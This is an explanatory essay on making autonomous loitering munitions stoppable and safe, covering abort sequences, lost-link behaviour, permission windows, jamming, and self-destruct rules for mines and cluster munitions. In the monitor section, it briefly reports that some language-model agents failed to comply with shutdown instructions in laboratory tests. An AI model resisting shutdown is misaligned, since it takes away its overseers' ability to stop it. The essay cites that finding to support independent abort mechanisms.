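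The ICRC has called for new binding rules since 2021. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and enough human supervision to allow "timely intervention and deactivation". The ICRC takes part in the talks, but its agreement is not needed for consensus because it is not a state.

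These positions lead to different designs for the munition. Under the American directive, it could fly without a link if it stops at its limits and passes the other checks. Under the ICRC's proposal, someone would have to supervise it and be able to step in, which might keep it on the ground wherever the enemy jams the radio. That would protect civilians from an attack nobody can call off, but it would also let an army with good jammers ground such weapons. States that rely on these munitions are unlikely to accept the proposal without an exception. One possible compromise is to allow flights without a link only in areas without civilians and only for a few minutes, after which the munition must shut itself down.

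## How is a launched weapon stopped, and what if the order cannot reach it?

To call off the invented munition in flight, somebody has to notice that the attack should not go ahead and send a command the munition accepts while it can still turn away. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, the munition has only the instructions it carried at launch. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) covers both situations. Its 36 recommendations apply to uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. A weapons programme may depart from them, but it should record its engineering reasons and get approval from the official who accepts the risk.

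### From the abort switch to the confirmation

The parts of an abort form a sequence, though the guide covers them under separate headings. Suppose the munition is diving at a radar vehicle when the operator sees a bus pull up beside the vehicle.

1. Command: the operator works the abort switch. In the guide's example this takes two separate actions in a fixed order, so that a stray elbow can't end a mission. The command also specifies whether to abort one dive or the whole mission.
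2. Authentication: the munition checks that the message comes from whoever is authorised to control it, and that the command is valid in its current state. If either check fails, it rejects the command, reports the failure and falls back on a preset action.
3. Interruption: the munition breaks off the dive and stops the sequence that would set off the warhead.
4. Transition: it moves to a safe state, one that poses an acceptable risk for its current task and surroundings.
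5. Confirmation: it reports its new state, and the operator's screen shows that the attack is off.

Until the munition confirms that it has aborted, the operator should treat it as dangerous. Without a reply, he can't tell whether it missed the command or carried it out and then failed to respond. He will naturally send the command again, so engineers must ensure that a repeated abort command does not undo the first.

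Late messages are another hazard. If jamming delays an operator's order for the munition to resume its search, that order might arrive just after a later abort command and cancel it. The Department of Defense therefore suggests giving important commands a time of validity and limiting how long an undelivered message can still take effect. It also wants operators to be able to abort a single member of a swarm, in case one drone fails to act on an order to the whole group.

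An abort can also be a mistake. In June 2017 the US Navy tested an SM-3 interceptor against a ballistic missile target. According to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*, a sailor running the data link marked the target as friendly, which made the interceptor destroy itself. In a real attack that error could have let a warhead through, so a second action on the switch makes sense for missile defence. For the invented munition, a mistaken abort usually wastes one munition, while a slow one may kill a busload of people. A single large button would probably be better there. (An enemy who forges an abort is a different problem, which authentication has to solve.)

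### Why the safe state changes during the flight

The guide uses an armed weapon to show that whether a state is safe can depend on the moment. Being armed is unsafe while the weapon is in transit to the front, but acceptable, "except to the enemy", when it is engaging a target. The guide's glossary defines a safe state more strictly, as one in which a system can do no harm to anyone or anything. No munition in the air could meet that definition, because it can always fall on somebody, so the definition that depends on the moment is the useful one.

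The table applies it to the invented munition. The entries are inferences and assume that the fuze can return to its disarmed condition after arming, which some fuzes cannot do.

| Phase | A reasonable safe state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On the launcher | Motor off, warhead disarmed | Crews are working beside it |
| Climbing over its own side's troops | Motor on, warhead disarmed, heading for a clear area | Cutting the motor would drop it on them |
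| Searching the square | Circling, with no permission to dive | The operator may want to resume |
| First 12 seconds of the dive | Climbing away, warhead disarmed | It still has room to turn |
| Last 3 seconds of the dive | Warhead disarmed | It can no longer turn away in time |

Someone has to work all this out beforehand, and it is easy to get wrong. The guide describes an uncrewed boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat detected the failure and went into its preset safe state, which was to spin in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative for the boat, but it would make an aircraft crash.

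### A simple monitor over a complex controller

The munition's recognition software was trained on examples, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do. The Department of Defense acknowledges that no finite amount of testing is certain to reveal every outcome, and that some software can respond differently to the same situation. If the abort order had to pass through that software, the operator would be relying on the least predictable part of the weapon just when it may be going wrong.

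The guide therefore recommends keeping the abort function separate from AI software, as a "bypass mechanism (back door)" around anything in the AI that would otherwise block it. The abort may also need its own command pathway, so that one fault can't disable both pathways. The invented munition could have a second radio receiver and a small processor that can disarm the warhead and order a climb even if the recognition software has frozen. In laboratory tests, some language-model agents have failed to comply with shutdown instructions, which is another reason not to route an abort through learned software.

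Keeping the abort separate from the recognition software also makes updates less risky. A field engineer who patches that software to cope with camouflage netting doesn't have to prove again that the abort works, provided the patch cannot affect it.

The abort depends on a person, but a similar arrangement can work without one. The guide cites a standard for uncrewed aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, in which a complex function that nobody has fully verified flies the aircraft while a simple, verified monitor tracks it. If the aircraft is about to leave its permitted limits, the monitor switches control to an equally simple recovery function, such as "turn back and climb". The monitor checks only whether the aircraft could still recover if the complex function's plan were bad, so it does not have to evaluate the plan itself.

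Suppose the munition is flying at 30 metres per second straight towards the edge of its square. (The numbers are illustrative.) The monitor takes half a second to react, during which the munition covers 15 metres, and the munition's tightest turn has a radius of 150 metres. The monitor must therefore take over at least 165 metres before the edge. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would push the munition outwards as it turns, raising the distance to about 260 metres. Engineers can check a rule like this for every speed, heading and wind they expect, which they could never do for the recognition software.

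The monitor is good at enforcing limits of place and time, and it can block a dive when the munition has no valid permission. It can't distinguish a military radar from the weather service's truck, because that requires the same software it is supposed to check. As a partial remedy, the guide suggests that designers set confidence limits for a learned model and have the system reject any result outside them and refer the decision to a person. This helps with an unfamiliar vehicle, but not with a truck that the software confidently misidentifies.

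A monitor also depends on accurate inputs. If the satellite navigation signal is wrong, the monitor may place the munition inside the square when it is 2 km outside. A second source of position, such as motion sensors that track the munition's movements, would at least reveal the discrepancy, and the monitor could then block any attack until someone resolves it.

### A bus nine seconds before impact

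Even a perfect abort system needs time. Suppose the operator sees the bus 9 seconds before impact. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Time taken | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| The operator sees the bus | – | 9 s |
| He decides to abort and works the switch | 4 s | 5 s |
| The command reaches the munition and passes its checks | 1 s | 4 s |
| The munition turns away | 3 s | 1 s |

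The bus survives with one second to spare. A one-second delay in the video would remove that margin, because the explosion would be a second closer than the operator thinks. He also has no time for a second attempt. He sends the command with 5 seconds left, and a reply could reach him with 3 seconds left. If none comes and he tries again, the new command arrives with 2 seconds left, but the turn takes 3. His console should therefore send the abort several times in quick succession without waiting for an answer.

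Decision times also vary. If they follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, the operator is fast enough about 75 per cent of the time. This rises to about 98 per cent if he sees the bus two seconds earlier, and falls to 50 per cent if he sees it one second later.

Designers can gain time by making the dive shallower and slower, but this also gives the enemy's gunners more time. The munition could also disarm its warhead before it turns. If disarming takes half a second, the operator needs only 5.5 seconds in all to prevent the explosion, though a disarmed munition that hits the ground at speed could still kill someone. Disarming first and then turning seems clearly better than relying on the turn alone.

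### What Patriot crews did with a minute

Four seconds is a fair guess for an operator who is watching closely and ready to doubt the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews had much longer and still shot down two friendly aircraft.

Patriot is a US Army system that defends against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, worked on such systems for more than 35 years.

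On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the computer of a US Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Tornado's identification system gave no reply, probably because of a power failure that the airmen didn't know about. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the Patriot crew could see little of the wider air traffic. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

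Afterwards commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then interference between radars made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. A tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

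An Army board concluded that the director had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls that hindsight bias. He has a good point, because the crew thought a ballistic missile was coming and had been taught to believe the computer, so they saw no reason to use their power to abort.

The Tornado's crew died because people accepted a wrong classification, whereas the F-18's pilot died because people misunderstood what state their own system was in. The safety guide recommends that operators verify a system's state before acting and know when it is behaving autonomously, which addresses the F-18 failure more directly than the Tornado one.

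The proportion of friendly aircraft in the sky also matters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. One serious misclassification in about 20,000 flights would produce two such accidents. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions, and called for more operator control.

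Hawley doubts that more formal human control achieves much. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in correctly within a minute, and he thinks it is largely unreasonable to expect them to. He wants crews to train longer on hard cases and learn from experience when to distrust the system. Overcorrecting is also dangerous. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, but luckily no more came.

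A more recent accident suggests that giving the order to stop can be slow. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American fighters returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile narrowly missed. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and the people on watch did not know that their identification system had failed. The case is good evidence that confusion can delay a stop order far longer than the radio link does, though it is not evidence about automatic modes, because a captain chose to fire.

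All three accidents happened in air defence, where a crew that hesitates may die. The hypothetical munition's operator is in no such danger and might be more willing to abort, but he has seconds to do so, not a minute. One remedy is to require his approval for each attack while the link works, so that the munition reports a target and keeps circling until he approves the dive. If he were inattentive, the result would then be a missed target instead of a wrongful attack. Some fleeting targets would escape during the wait, and the remedy doesn't help once the link is lost.

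### What the munition does when the link fails

The first decision is how long a silence must last to count as a lost link. A munition that reacted to every half-second dropout would never finish a search, while one that waited five minutes would spend much of its flight beyond anyone's control. The Department of Defense recommends that a system return to a safe state after a preset period of unexpected silence, and that it distinguish such silence from silence its users planned. The department's guide gives an example of what can happen if nobody programs a response: a drone with no return point in its navigation software keeps flying until it is out of range.

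There are five basic responses.

| Response | Main advantage | Main danger | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return home | The force gets the munition back | A live warhead arrives among its own troops, and the enemy may follow it to the launch site | Plenty of battery and a cleared landing place |
| Continue the attack | Jamming doesn't end the mission | Nobody can call off a mistake | A short search where there are no civilians |
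| Hold fire | The operator can resume if the link returns | It uses up the battery while the target escapes | Brief outages |
| Divert | It takes the munition away from people | The chosen spot may no longer be empty | Longer outages |
| Self-destruct | The enemy doesn't capture it intact | Fragments fall on whatever is below | Open sea or empty ground, with no safe place to land |

A munition can use several of these in turn. It might hold fire as soon as the link drops, wait a few minutes and then divert to a spot the operator chose before launch. It must leave with enough power to get there. The square's diagonal is about 14 km, so at 30 metres per second a munition in one corner needs almost eight minutes to reach a landing place in the opposite corner. The guide recommends choosing such alternative recovery points according to the remaining fuel or battery, and letting the operator change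 them during the mission.

An army's choice depends on whether it worries more about wrongful attacks or about jamming. The guide leans towards caution, saying that during unexpected communication trouble a weapon should not attack targets that no operator had selected beforehand. Taken literally, this would make the invented munition hold fire during any such outage, because its operator never selects a particular vehicle. But elsewhere the guide accepts weapons that fire on criteria a person set before launch, if they have the senior approval that Directive 3000.09 requires. An army could therefore argue either for holding fire or for continuing to attack.

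After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small loitering munition that could search about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers. It passed its tests, according to Work (2021), a former deputy defense secretary, in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. But officials worried about unintended attacks, especially if it searched for longer or over a wider area, and never fielded it. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would also have cost more and created new vulnerabilities. The invented munition searches a smaller area, 100 square kilometres, but the same objection applies whenever its link is down.

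Restoring the link is also dangerous. The guide gives the example of a drone that receives a command to fire just before it loses contact and heads for home. If contact returns, the drone and its weapons should revert to the planned state. Letting the old firing command take effect then would be reckless, because the people who gave it have not seen the target since.

### Permission that runs out

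An authorisation window is a compromise between holding fire at once and attacking indefinitely. The munition may attack without further contact for a fixed time, after which its permission lapses unless a person renews it. The Department of Defense recommends such a time limit, suited to the mission, for targets that an operator has already confirmed. A time limit can also apply to the invented munition's general permission to attack radar vehicles.

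The right length for the window depends on how long outages last. Suppose the window starts when the link drops, and outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 4 minutes, so many are short and a few are long. The chance that an outage lasts longer than *t* minutes is then e^(−*t*/4). The chance that it outlasts a 10-minute window is e^(−2.5), or about 8 per cent. The table compares other windows. These numbers are illustrative and are not based on battlefield data.

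| Window | Outages in which permission lapses | Average time per outage when the munition may attack and nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 61% | 1.6 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 29% | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8% | 3.7 minutes |
| 20 minutes | Under 1% | 4.0 minutes |

A 2-minute window would interrupt most missions that suffer an outage. A 20-minute window would interrupt almost none, but in a rare long outage it would let the munition attack on information twice as old as a 10-minute window would allow. The average in the last column barely reflects this danger, because most outages end within a few minutes whatever the window is. If a bus passes the radar every 15 minutes, there is a two-in-three chance that one will pass during a 10-minute outage. Over an empty desert, the longer window might be acceptable.

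In practice, the window starts when a person last renewed permission, which may be some time before the link drops. If the operator renews every 2 minutes, permission has 8 to 10 minutes left when an outage begins, and it lapses in about 11 per cent of outages instead of 8 per cent.

Deliberate jamming would change the figures more. Under an exponential distribution, an outage that has already lasted 10 minutes will last another 4 on average, but a jammer that has been on for 10 minutes may well stay on all day. If one outage in five is jamming that lasts for the rest of the flight, and the others follow the original distribution, a 10-minute window lapses in about 27 per cent of outages. An army that set its windows using peacetime data would lose more missions than it expected, and its commanders would be tempted to lengthen the windows.

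The munition also needs a rule for when its permission expires during a dive. If permission expires 2 seconds before impact, the munition can't turn away in time. The simplest rule is that it may start a dive only if its permission will last until impact. If a dive takes 15 seconds, the munition would not start one in the last 15 seconds before its permission expires.

### Jamming in Ukraine and the last stretch of flight

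Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, expected fast fighting under degraded communications to create a need for more autonomy, as it has in Ukraine. Both armies there jam the radio links of small attack drones. The links tend to fail close to the target, where the drone is low, hills and buildings block the signal, and the defender's jammers are strongest.

Drone makers have responded to radio jamming in two main ways. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect. Others use onboard terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the drone's camera and processor keep it on course for the last part of the flight. Russia's V2U is reportedly more autonomous and finds its own targets.

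Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack after losing its link, so the last chance to abort comes when the link fails rather than just before impact. Suppose a drone locks onto a truck 500 metres away, loses its link at that point and flies at 25 metres per second. The operator cannot reach it during the 20 seconds before impact. If a bus appears with 9 seconds left, the operator cannot abort the strike. Under US definitions, this drone is only semi-autonomous because a person selected the truck, yet it is harder to stop than a fully autonomous munition with a working link.

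Operators can regain some of that control. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable can receive an abort order until impact, unless the cable breaks. Locking on later shortens the time during which the operator cannot stop the drone, but the link may fail before the drone has a target. The drone could also climb away if its camera loses the truck or the image changes sharply, though smoke would then protect many legitimate targets.

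An abort command may get through jamming that ruins the video, because it is short enough for the sender to repeat many times and spread over a wide band of frequencies. But without video, the operator can't see a reason to abort, such as a bus near the target. A separate abort channel is therefore most useful when someone else is watching, such as a scout on a hill or the crew of a second drone, and can tell the operator to stop the attack.

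### Withdraw at once, restore slowly

Jamming is often intermittent, so a weapon may lose and regain its link or its satellite navigation many times in one flight. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Army's West Point academy, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli asks what should happen when conditions improve. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading looks good, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching the jamming on and off.

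Oktenli proposes that the weapon lose a permission immediately when the evidence for it fails, and regain it only after good evidence has persisted for a while, an independent sensor has confirmed that evidence, a person has approved, or some combination of these. Engineers use the same principle, called hysteresis, in thermostats, which would otherwise switch a boiler on and off constantly around the set temperature. Oktenli would also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the munition regains permission to attack one vehicle and its sensors then switch to another, it has to regain permission for the new target.

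One objection is that an enemy would jam all the time to protect its radars. Oktenli replies that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose basis has failed. It could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or fly to a waiting area, and it might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several onboard sensors agreed on them. He argues that leaving every permission in place would authorize the weapon to fire even when the basis for doing so was uncertain.

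The reply is convincing about wrongful attacks, but slow restoration also means that an enemy needs less jamming to stop the weapon. If the munition needs 30 seconds of uninterrupted good signal to regain its permission, an enemy who transmits for one second in every 25 will keep it from attacking for the whole flight. Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can take fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, and his rule would give the enemy another reason to use it. A designer could reduce this problem by letting good evidence accumulate across short interruptions, or by letting the operator restore permission during a clear interval after looking at the target.

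A munition also cannot always withdraw immediately. If the link drops briefly 2 seconds before impact, the munition has no time to turn away, and trying to might send it into the house next door. The most it can safely do then is disarm, but a designer may not want one missing radio message to make a valid attack fail. The rule therefore needs a point in the dive after which only certain events, such as a confirmed abort command, can still stop the attack.

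With these changes the proposal is a good one, particularly where civilians are near the target. Oktenli doesn't suggest one recovery time for all weapons, and a ship defending itself against a volley of missiles could hardly wait 30 seconds. The essay reports no trials, so it is unknown how many wrongful attacks the rule would prevent, or how many legitimate ones. To find out, Oktenli describes a test in which testers would jam and deceive a weapon, record what it is permitted to do at each moment, and look for cases where permission returns too early.

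## How is a weapon made harmless after its mission?

If the invented munition breaks off its dive, or circles for an hour without finding a radar vehicle, it still comes down somewhere with its explosive charge. Navies faced a similar problem more than a century ago with mines that drifted away and torpedoes that missed, and they agreed on some of the earliest rules for making a weapon harmless.

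### Loose mines and missed torpedoes

The *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) covers sea mines that explode when a ship touches them. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so once it has missed its target.

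These rules do not legally apply to loitering munitions, but they fit them well. A drifting mine is like a munition that has lost its link, and a torpedo that has missed is like one that has found nothing to attack. The invented munition can fly for only an hour, so it would stop attacking in time. But the convention requires the weapon to be harmless, and a munition lying in a field with a live warhead is still dangerous.

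The convention is weak because it applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also leaves out modern influence mines, which detect a passing ship without touching it and are more capable than the mines it covers. The study concludes that the convention has nevertheless influenced customary law on sea mines. Sea mines are still a danger, and in May 2026 the US Navy warned ships about mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Ceder (2026), in *Pentagon assures safe passage through Strait of Hormuz despite presence of mines*.

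### One live mine in a thousand

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, usually called Amended Protocol II, sets numerical limits for mines on land. It is part of the CCW, the treaty under which governments are also debating autonomous weapons. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations.

The protocol's strictest standards cover anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that permanently deactivates it, such as a battery that runs out, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standards unless soldiers mark, fence and watch the minefield. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible",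 and the protocol sets no failure rates for them.

Suppose an army scatters 1,000 anti-personnel mines that only just meet the standard. After 30 days, 900 have blown themselves up and 100 have not. The standard allows only one mine to still work on day 120, so the backup can fail in at most one of those 100. Neither mechanism needs a failure rate as low as 0.1 per cent on its own, because a 10 per cent failure rate multiplied by a 1 per cent failure rate gives 0.1 per cent.

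That multiplication is valid only if the two mechanisms fail independently. Suppose a faulty circuit in 5 of the 1,000 mines both stops the self-destruct timer and keeps the battery from draining. Those 5 stay live. The backup works in 99 per cent of the other 95 mines that failed to self-destruct, which leaves about one more, for a total of about six live mines instead of one.

A manufacturer that tested the two mechanisms separately would not detect this. It would find that self-destruction fails in 10 per cent of mines and the backup in about 1.5 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives 1.5 live mines per 1,000, a quarter of the true number. The protocol limits the combined failure rate, so a manufacturer should test both mechanisms on the same mines, under the conditions soldiers will meet.

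### What a contractor found in Kuwait

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, shows how far field results can differ from tests. The Pentagon claimed that its self-destructing mines worked 99.99 per cent of the time. It had tested almost 67,000 at a proving ground over 14 years, and none remained live afterwards. If even one mine in 20,000 stayed live under those conditions, a test that large would probably have found at least one.

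American forces reported using about 118,000 such mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the claimed dud rate, about 12 should have failed, but a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 duds there.

The Pentagon disputed the data and suggested that the contractor's staff had misidentified some of the ordnance. The contractor did list 746 artillery-delivered anti-tank mines of one type, although the Marines said they had fired only 432 of that type. But the list also includes 1,046 air-dropped Gator mines. That is 0.9 per cent of all the Gators that American forces reported dropping in the war, or about 90 times the claimed failure rate. Some Pentagon experts speculated that the forces had used many more mines than they reported. At the claimed rate, however, 1,046 duds would require more than 10 million Gators, and the forces had taken only about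 2.2 million mines of all kinds to the region.

The Pentagon's figure was almost certainly wrong for battlefield conditions. The mines could still have passed the later protocol's 30-day test, which allows 10 per cent to survive. A 1998 Army manual gave a self-destruct failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent. At that rate, a full load of 960 mines from the dispenser in Sampson (2026), *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*, would leave 19 to 48 unexploded.

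GAO also gives reasons to worry that many mines could fail from the same cause. All American mines since 1970 have used the same design for self-destruction and self-deactivation. Army manuals warn that self-destructing mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces, which would affect many mines in the same field at once. Former employees of the contractor thought they had seen Gator duds explode more than a year after the war with no apparent trigger, perhaps because of the heat. The batteries should have died within 120 days, so if the employees were right, a deactivated mine can still explode.

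### Three ways to end the danger

The table compares self-destruction with self-neutralisation and self-deactivation, both of which leave the munition inoperable but intact. Most entries are inferences from how the mechanisms work, and the drawbacks vary with the design.

| Mechanism | Speed | Danger to bystanders | Visible proof of safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | Immediate, at the set time | Blast and fragments, often without warning | Good, if searchers find the crater and fragments | Extra parts, but little clearance if it works |
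| Self-neutralisation | Immediate, once the mechanism acts | Lower, but the charge remains | Poor, unless the weapon has a reliable indicator | Extra parts and later clearance |
| Self-deactivation | Slow, often days or months | The weapon may stay live until then, and the charge remains | Usually none | Cheap to build, but needs later clearance |

The danger of self-destruction came up again in March 2026, when photographs showed what experts identified as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines near Shiraz, Iran. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), this appeared to be the first American use of land mines in more than two decades. Iranian state media reported several deaths and said some of the devices exploded after people handled them. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that such a mine "could just spontaneously detonate" near people who do not know it is there. US Central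 Command declined to comment.

Nobody has shown that a self-destruct timer caused any of those deaths. But the timing is a hazard even when the mechanism works. American scatterable mines self-destruct at 80 to 100 per cent of the set time, so a mine with a 15-day setting may explode at any moment between day 12 and day 15. Someone who comes across it cannot know the setting.

Self-neutralisation and self-deactivation disable a mine without exploding it, but a mine disabled this way looks much like a live one. American disposal teams therefore wait 22 days before dealing with Gator duds. This is the longest self-destruct setting plus a safety margin of about half that time. Even then, they normally blow up the duds from a distance.

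When a munition comes down near people, it is usually safest to disarm it at once and let its battery run out as a backup. Over empty ground, self-destruction is better because it leaves much less for anyone to find or for an enemy to reuse.

### An exception for sensor-guided submunitions

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, partly because those that fail to explode can kill people for years afterwards. It exempts a weapon that meets all of the following conditions:

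- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A submunition like this is in effect a small autonomous weapon, since it finds its own target after release. The exception favors precise weapons and requires two mechanisms for making them harmless, but it sets no maximum failure rate, so a weapon could qualify even if both mechanisms often failed.

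The United States, which has not joined the convention, chose a performance standard instead. A 2008 policy set a ban, starting in 2019, on its forces using cluster munitions that leave more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. The Pentagon postponed the ban indefinitely in 2017, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026). A failure rate measures the danger left for civilians, but it is only as reliable as the tests used to estimate it. The convention's limit on the number of submunitions is cruder but harder to get around, because an exempt weapon would leave at most nine unexploded even if every mechanism in it failed.

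### The CBU-105 in Yemen

The CBU-105 is an American bomb that releases ten canisters, each with four submunitions that search for vehicles. With 40 submunitions, it falls outside the exception however reliable it is. In a product sheet quoted by Truthout, its manufacturer, Textron, advertised two self-destruct modes and a timer that deactivates any unexploded warhead, "leaving a clean battlefield". The US government claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent.

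Human Rights Watch (2016) investigated the Saudi-led coalition's use of the bomb in Yemen and found that after at least three attacks, in Saada, Sanaa and Amran, canisters lay on the ground with submunitions still attached. Photographs from Amran, where the bombs fell near a cement factory in February 2016, show one canister with all four submunitions, two canisters with two each, and a loose, unexploded submunition.

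That makes nine failures in one attack. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, nine failures would typically take 900 submunitions, or more than 22 bombs, and nothing in the witnesses' accounts suggests a raid of that size. The photographs do not show the overall failure rate, because investigators were looking for duds and did not know how many bombs had worked. But they are strong evidence that the bombs at Amran failed much more often than claimed.

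The official figure could still be correct, depending on which submunitions it counts. American export rules limit the unexploded ordnance that a cluster munition leaves "after arming". A submunition that never separates from its canister may never have armed, so a tester might not count it. The protocol on mines has a similar gap, because its percentages cover only activated mines. The attached submunitions may also have deactivated themselves as advertised, which a photograph could not show. A farmer who found one would still need an expert to remove it.

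A Textron spokesman called the weapon "intelligent" and said it targets armoured vehicles, but Human Rights Watch found no sign of armoured vehicles in any of the attacks it documented. Without armoured vehicles to hit, nearly every submunition has to rely on its self-destruct mechanism, so using the bomb against the wrong kind of target also leaves more duds.

### A loitering munition that finds no target

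The invented munition, too, may well spend its hour over a square with no radar vehicle in it. The best outcome is that it lands where the operator chose beforehand, with its motor off and its warhead disarmed. The force then gets back an expensive weapon, and nobody else finds it. But the recovery team has to approach an explosive charge with only the munition's own report that it is safe.

A waiting period like the one for Gator duds would help, but only if the fuze cannot work without its battery. If the battery can power the fuze for 8 hours after landing, the team could wait 12 hours and then approach, preferably sending a robot first. The wait also gives the enemy 12 hours to reach the munition before the team does. A team in a hurry could instead destroy the munition where it lies.

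Ditching a munition in the sea or a lake keeps it away from houses and roads, but the charge is still in it, and a fishing net can bring it up years later. An army should therefore choose deep water, disarm the warhead before impact and record the position. On land, ditching makes sense mainly when the munition cannot reach its landing place.

A dud is more dangerous than any of these. It has armed its warhead, dived and hit the ground without exploding, so at least one part has failed and the impact may have damaged others. If the self-destruct mechanism uses the same detonator as the main attack, one fault may disable both. The cluster munitions treaty addresses part of this problem by defining a self-destruction mechanism as one "in addition to the primary initiating mechanism". A loitering munition should also have a separate self-destruct mechanism, and it should work even after a hard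 landing.

Suppose A launches 1,000 munitions, 300 of which find a target and dive. If 5 per cent of those fail to explode, 15 duds remain. If 5 per cent of the other 700 miss their landing place, another 35 lie somewhere in the countryside. These numbers are only illustrative, but an army that tests only the warhead's reliability may overlook the larger source of unexploded munitions.

### Unexploded drones in Ukraine

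Ukraine has many duds and crashed drones, but the available reports rarely identify a munition that came down because it found no target. UN News (2026) describes unexploded drones as a danger to people far from the front, even after attacks that cause no casualties. The *Explosive Ordnance Guide for Ukraine*, a handbook from the Geneva mine-clearance centre GICHD, has a separate chapter on loitering munitions.

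Jamming can also bring down a drone with its warhead intact. In August 2026 the Russian defence ministry published footage of engineers making safe a Ukrainian strike drone after electronic jamming in the Zaporizhzhia region, according to RT's *МО России показало работу сапёров по обезвреживанию БПЛА ВСУ* (2026). A month earlier, a Russian engineer described clearing an unexploded improvised munition of about 100 kg that a Ukrainian drone had carried, as Koshelenko (2026) reported in *Сапер Лудик разминировал 100-килограммовый боеприпас с дрона ВСУ*. Both accounts come from Russian state media, and neither indicates how often this happens. They illustrate why jamming a drone may only move the danger from the target to where the drone lands.

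Improvised weapons are harder to recover because there may be no manual for them. According to Euromaidan Press' *Every object is a maybe*, munitions and drones that Ukrainian teams encounter may have motion or seismic sensors, touch triggers or radio detonators, and no two devices are the same. Some munitions lie still after landing and explode later on remote command. The teams must also watch for Russian drones overhead before entering an area. In these conditions, even a munition that has disarmed itself correctly may lie untouched for a long time, because a disposal expert has no reason to trust it.

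### Who has to clear what is left

Legal responsibility for clearing mines depends mainly on who controls the land. Under Amended Protocol II, each side must clear or secure the mines in the territory it controls without delay after active hostilities end. A side that laid mines in areas it has since lost must share its records and help clear them as far as the other side permits. For scattered mines, those records must include the area, the number and type of mines, when they were laid and their self-destruct settings.

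The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground. That excludes a loitering munition in flight, but arguably includes one that lands and waits for a vehicle. An ordinary dud falls under Protocol V of the same convention, which covers unexploded and abandoned ordnance. In the text published by the UK government (2023), whoever controls the territory is responsible for clearing it, and a user who does not control it must provide assistance "where feasible". Users must also share what they know about the ordnance, as far as practicable and subject to their security interests.

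The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* sets a firmer deadline, giving a state ten years after active hostilities end to clear the remnants on its territory. The state can ask for extensions of up to five years each.

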